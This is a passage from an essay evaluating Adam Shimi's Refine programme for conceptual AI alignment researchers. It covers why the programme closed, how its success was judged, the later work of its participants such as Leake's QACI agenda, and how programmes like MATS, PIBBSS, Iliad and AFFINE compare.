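Shimi gave three reasons for not planning another cohort. Running Refine so that it fully aimed at its target would take more effort. SERI MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual alignment research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He also considered his epistemology work far more fundamental and neglected than field-building, at least in the climate of the time.

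Shimi advertised too narrowly, selected too loosely and taught some things too late, but he knew this and could have tried to correct it in a second cohort. These mistakes are a reason to close the programme only if correcting them wasn't worth the effort, which depends on the programme's target and on what else Shimi could have been doing.

Shimi's appeal to SERI MATS is in tension with his criticism in July that it mainly produced more people for existing agendas, leaving the gap Refine was supposed to fill. Replying to a question under Conjecture's post, he said that he had shared material with the organisers on productive mistakes and the untidy history of science, and that they were trying to give participants a broader view of the field. He did not expect SERI MATS to reach people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might. He added that most of these programmes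 had not existed or were not well established when he conceived Refine. This is a reasonable argument that the need for Refine had shrunk, but by his own account the remaining need was to find unusual people, and Refine had also fallen short on that.

The remaining argument is about the best use of Shimi's time. If he was right about his research plan, that was a good reason for him to stop, but it is a much weaker reason for nobody to run such a programme. Someone who was better at field-building and had no research plan of their own would reach a different conclusion from the same argument, although they would first have needed to find a generalist mentor, and Shimi had been the only one.

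The number of participants who succeeded adds little to Shimi's case. Suppose a programme like Refine turned one participant in five into a researcher with a radically different agenda, which would be a remarkable rate given how few such researchers the field had. If each participant's chances were independent, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A low count was even more likely because Shimi judged the participants within weeks, and an agenda takes years to develop.

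Shimi's is also the only verdict readers can see. He had designed the programme, chosen the participants and done much of the mentoring, and by November he wanted to do something else. This does not make him wrong, and organisers are usually tempted to be too generous to their own programmes. But he had promised a check by five outside researchers, and their individual verdicts are not in the retrospective and do not seem to have appeared elsewhere. The retrospective mentions only feedback from unnamed alignment researchers, mainly about how well participants understood the problem rather than whether their research was exciting or new.

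### What Shimi did next

Conjecture planned to combine the epistemology team's work with interpretability, the study of large language models and the building of research tools in a single agenda for the whole company. It still believed that a larger portfolio of bets gave the best chance of success, but decided it had too little money to pursue one. The trial of methodological therapy was to begin with the company's interpretability researchers and Refine's participants. There seems to be no published account of how the trial went or what eventually became of the team. By December 2024, Conjecture was presenting a roadmap for what it called "cognitive software".

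Shimi kept writing about how people produce knowledge. He renamed his blog "For Methods", a reply to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method*, and said he now cared most about the techniques people use to do difficult things, in crafts and sports as well as science. His first large subject was the reconstruction of family trees, which biologists do for species and linguists do for languages.

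Shimi also turned to public argument about AI risk. Alfour named him as one of his co-authors on *The Compendium*, with Leahy, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. In replies to readers, Shimi said the adversarial tone of its prologue was deliberate, and that he and his co-authors were working to improve a section several people had found too thin. He does not appear to have changed his verdict on Refine.

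## Whether the verdict was too harsh

In June 2023, an anonymous critique of Conjecture on the EA Forum devoted two sentences to Refine. Relying on Shimi's retrospective, the critics wrote that "it seems like this project wasn't successful at achieving its goals". They offered no other evidence about the programme, so their judgement adds little to Shimi's own. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece", though they agreed that the company's research output had been weak. Their reply did not mention Refine.

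In May 2024, a commenter on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. The commenter disagreed with his measure of success and agreed with another commenter that three months was clearly too short. They had asked Shimi about the programme more than a year earlier, and he hadn't thought there was much to say beyond his post.

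### What should count as success

The commenter thought it "a bit harsh" to judge Refine only by whether it led to genuinely new directions, because even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one. Its most common successes would be variations on existing approaches. By that standard, the two participants who were pursuing their own research bets in November 2022 had already succeeded.

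Shimi could accept nearly all of this, since his score said only that none of the participants had met the target he had set.

If new directions are as rare as the commenter expected, and only one participant in twenty would eventually develop one, Shimi would have had to run four cohorts of five to expect one success. Stipends would have cost only about $180,000, before tax, travel and housing, but mentoring would have taken him a year that he wanted for his own research.

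The gentler standard also weakens the case for a separate programme. MATS already trained people to extend existing approaches, and it had many more mentors. Refine would have needed to show that its participants' variations were better or more unusual than those from MATS, and nobody seems to have compared them. When a reader of Conjecture's retrospective asked whether MATS or similar programmes had statistics on the conceptual researchers they produced, Shimi didn't know of any. Without such figures, it is hard to say whether none out of five was a poor result.

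The other commenter in the 2024 discussion proposed instead judging Refine by whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to promising new directions. The signs would include resourcefulness, a talent for both generating ideas and discarding bad ones, and a willingness to face the hard parts of the problem. This measure would have suited a three-month programme better, since judges could look for these signs long before anyone had a finished agenda. But Shimi had selected people for resourcefulness, so some might have already met this standard when they arrived. The judges would have had to assess participants at the start as well to credit Refine with the result.

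### Three months, and the years since

Both commenters wanted a longer programme, but the one who defended Refine worried about the demands on the person running it. A long programme could hold back talented people who would have done better elsewhere, so it would have to be flexible. The other commenter thought organisers could handle this well enough to make the experiment worthwhile. That commenter offered to help design the programme, write parts of its grant applications and perhaps mentor, if somebody else led it.

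A short programme may give participants too little time, and an organiser who scores them within weeks may miss what they do next. The later work of Refine's participants is evidence mainly about the second problem. Of their agendas, Leake's is the best candidate for one that Shimi's score missed.

In 2023, Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are. Leake's launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, named question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) as the organization's "foremost agenda".

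In QACI, an AI sends a person at a computer a large file of random text, which Leake called the question. The person thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives, then pursues a goal that depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different.

For example, designers could define an AI's goal through a chain of imaginary days. On the first day, a person is asked to describe human values mathematically. On each later day, the person receives the previous answer and is asked to improve it. The chain ends when an answer opens with an agreed phrase and a formula, which becomes the AI's goal. None of these days has to take place, since the AI works out what the person would write, by rough guesswork or detailed simulation. It has no reason to distort the result, because its goal depends on the true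 answer. It also gains nothing by manipulating the real person, who finished answering before it began to pursue the goal.

Someone still has to specify mathematically for the AI which data in the world are the question and the answer. Orthogonal considered this easier than defining a physical object such as a diamond, because the target is only data with a causal link to a human. The AI would then serve whatever that human wanted, so it would fill the world with diamonds if the human cared about nothing else.

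Much of this grew out of Leake's work at Refine. Leake named PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that identifies its user, as an inspiration, and presented QACI as another component for building goals, like those in *goal-program bricks*. Orthogonal also kept the Insulated Goal-Program's division into two tasks, writing a formal goal and building an AI that pursues any formal goal it receives. One objection to the earlier proposal was that the most obvious goal-program needed an uploaded human mind. QACI partly answers this by letting the AI estimate the person's answers instead. The other objection, that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably adopts such a goal, still applies.

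By 2023, QACI looked like a research agenda. Leake and Persson put it into mathematical form in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. *The QACI alignment plan*, Orthogonal's index of posts, covers how to locate the data, how such an AI would behave over time, and the underlying view of ethics.

It is harder to say whether QACI was radically different. The index treats it as one way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in which an AI pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Christiano's 2012 formalisation belongs to the same family. Leake also wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of AI risk, and the institute is the best-known centre for agent foundations. But Kosoy has worked in that tradition too, and Shimi had named her as an example of the kind of researcher he wanted. If her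 agenda was different enough, QACI arguably was too, and Refine's score could rise to 1 out of 5.

This would not show whether the agenda was any good. Leake expected significant progress within months or years, but a commenter on Orthogonal's announcement regretted that LessWrong readers had engaged so little with the announcement or the research behind it. An Alignment Forum biography still online in early 2026 listed Leake as Orthogonal's head of research, though it may have been out of date.

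According to the announcement, Leake also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Refine. In April 2022, Shimi had hoped each participant would leave with one bet that deserved funding. Leake seems to have met that goal, whether or not QACI was original.

Gietelink Oldenziel joined the core team of Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training shapes what a neural network learns. The mathematician Daniel Murfet had established Timaeus's research agenda. The organization started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and by early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. Some of its researchers have since joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in starting Sequent, a non-profit that plans to pursue a range of theoretical and experimental approaches, any of which might fail.

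Most of the posts on Gietelink Oldenziel's forum page since mid-2024 are about events, courses and organisations, including announcements of three ILIAD conferences on the mathematics of alignment and a new alignment journal. He keeps most of his writing in collections of short notes, the format he found helpful at Refine. He would still count as a miss by Shimi's standard, because Timaeus's agenda was Murfet's. But he has helped build places where other people can work on alignment theory, which the target did not include.

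Iliad, the organisation behind the conferences, also hopes to incubate new research bets similar to Timaeus. Refine had a similar purpose, although one former participant's involvement does not make Iliad its successor. Linsefors was a mentor in 2026 at AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the foundations of alignment, as was Julia Persson, who had worked with Leake on the mathematics of QACI.

Chin's and Bricman's later careers cannot show what effect Refine had. Shimi picked resourceful people who already cared about alignment, and two of the five had deep contact with the field before they arrived. Some of them would probably have done notable work without Refine. The program may also have helped in ways that later jobs don't reveal, for instance by persuading someone to drop a bad idea. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but a cohort of five is too small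 for that comparison to show much.

The participants' later careers can still show whether Shimi scored the programme too early. If none of them had ever developed a distinct agenda, his score of zero would have been right, whatever the cause. Leake's work gives some reason to think Shimi judged at least one participant too early.

### Whether other programmes filled the gap

Shimi had justified closing Refine partly by pointing to MATS. In the comments on Conjecture's retrospective, a self-described fan of MATS doubted that the two programmes were alike, for three reasons:

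- MATS matched every participant with one mentor, while Refine's participants had none. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Shimi mentored them all, but nobody at Refine was working on a mentor's agenda.
- Refine aimed for people with radically different agendas of their own. Some MATS mentors might encourage this, but it was not part of the programme's general culture.
- MATS recruited almost entirely from effective altruists, rationalists and people already in AI safety, and seemed to favour applicants with existing work or connections there. Refine had drawn on much the same communities, but the commenter expected a second version to look further afield.

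Shimi conceded that MATS was unlikely to reach people with very different backgrounds. In the same reply, he said he had originally been frustrated partly because non-Americans had nothing to join in person and no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. He thought MATS, PIBBSS and newer programmes such as ARENA were now fixing this. Conjecture, which by June 2023 was the fiscal sponsor of both MATS and ARENA in London, also helped.

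A participant in MATS's 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds, which had moved towards apprenticeship. They had found the openness helpful but didn't know whether the organisers had intended it. If they remembered correctly, MATS was moving away from Refine's approach at about the time Shimi began to rely on that approach.

In 2024 yams and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other figures about what existing employers wanted, to make sure that MATS continued to meet "the talent needs of safety teams". One commenter called this the wrong goal if the field was heading in a poor direction. If 10,000 people did interpretability and 10 did agent foundations, the commenter argued, nearly all the jobs, money and concrete ideas would be in interpretability. A programme that followed demand would then train still more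 people for it, even if the other ten had the better approach.

The critic did not want MATS to turn into Refine, but thought that "we aren't Refine" was no argument against devoting part of MATS to people who might later join something like Refine. They accepted that funders limited what MATS could do. Someone from the MATS side replied that the organisation was reviewing its priorities. For its 2026 report on hiring, MATS again interviewed people at funders, think tanks, AI labs, non-profits and government bodies, typically founders, team leads and hiring managers. Such interviews are a sensible way to find out which jobs are hard to fill, but they cannot reveal demand for an approach that nobody has thought of yet.

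Shimi thought the PIBBSS programme might reach very different people. According to its *Retrospective*, PIBBSS was still pairing alignment mentors in 2024 with researchers from fields that study complex and intelligent behavior, most of whom had at least a PhD. It remained committed to a variety of approaches but had begun to focus on more concrete research directions. That January it had started an affiliate programme to support people for longer than a three-month fellowship, which addresses one of the complaints about Refine.

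PIBBSS's later work with Iliad drew on a narrower group. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025) offered mathematicians, physicists and researchers in related fields six weeks with established mentors to develop a research proposal. Iliad's *Announcement* of February 2026 replaced this with a month-long course and a three-month fellowship. In August, Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) added three more fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, on the grounds that little time might remain before very powerful AI. Theorists now have more programmes to join than they had in 2022. But these programmes last roughly as long as Refine did, rely on mentors, and would still be unlikely to recruit the linguist or sociologist Shimi was missing.

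AFFINE came closer to Refine's original aim. Its first seminar brought together thirty people in 2026, most with a background in science, technology or mathematics. The organisers thought that researchers still lacked a satisfactory way to state the alignment problem, and that most programmes made this worse by expecting results within months. A newcomer who has to produce something quickly will usually work within an existing framing of the problem. The organisers also expected AI systems to improve fastest at well-specified problems, which would leave people to find the right questions.

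If AFFINE's organisers are right about deadlines, Refine's deadlines may have undermined its aim. Shimi asked participants to question how others framed the problem, but he also gave them three blog post days and about ten weeks to find a promising bet. AFFINE's organisers told their participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and tried to work towards whatever the organisers secretly wanted. This continued until the organisers told them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

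AFFINE also relied less on mentors. Its organisers thought good ones were scarce and the usual mentor-student relationship discouraged independence. Participants mostly taught each other, using an app to show which topics they could explain. Shimi had instead tried to solve the problem with a generalist mentor, which left a programme of five people dependent on him.

Participants rated AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. These figures have the same weakness as Refine's exit survey, because people can enjoy a programme and learn a lot without finding a new way to frame the problem. The organisers admitted that they could not measure the freedom of thought they had hoped to encourage.

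They also reached one of Shimi's conclusions about teaching. Future seminars would begin with the hard problems and the obvious gaps in existing models, then leave participants more unscheduled time. AFFINE was planning a second seminar as early as the end of 2026. It was also planning a fellowship for longer-term thinking, which might give people the time that both commenters thought Refine had lacked.
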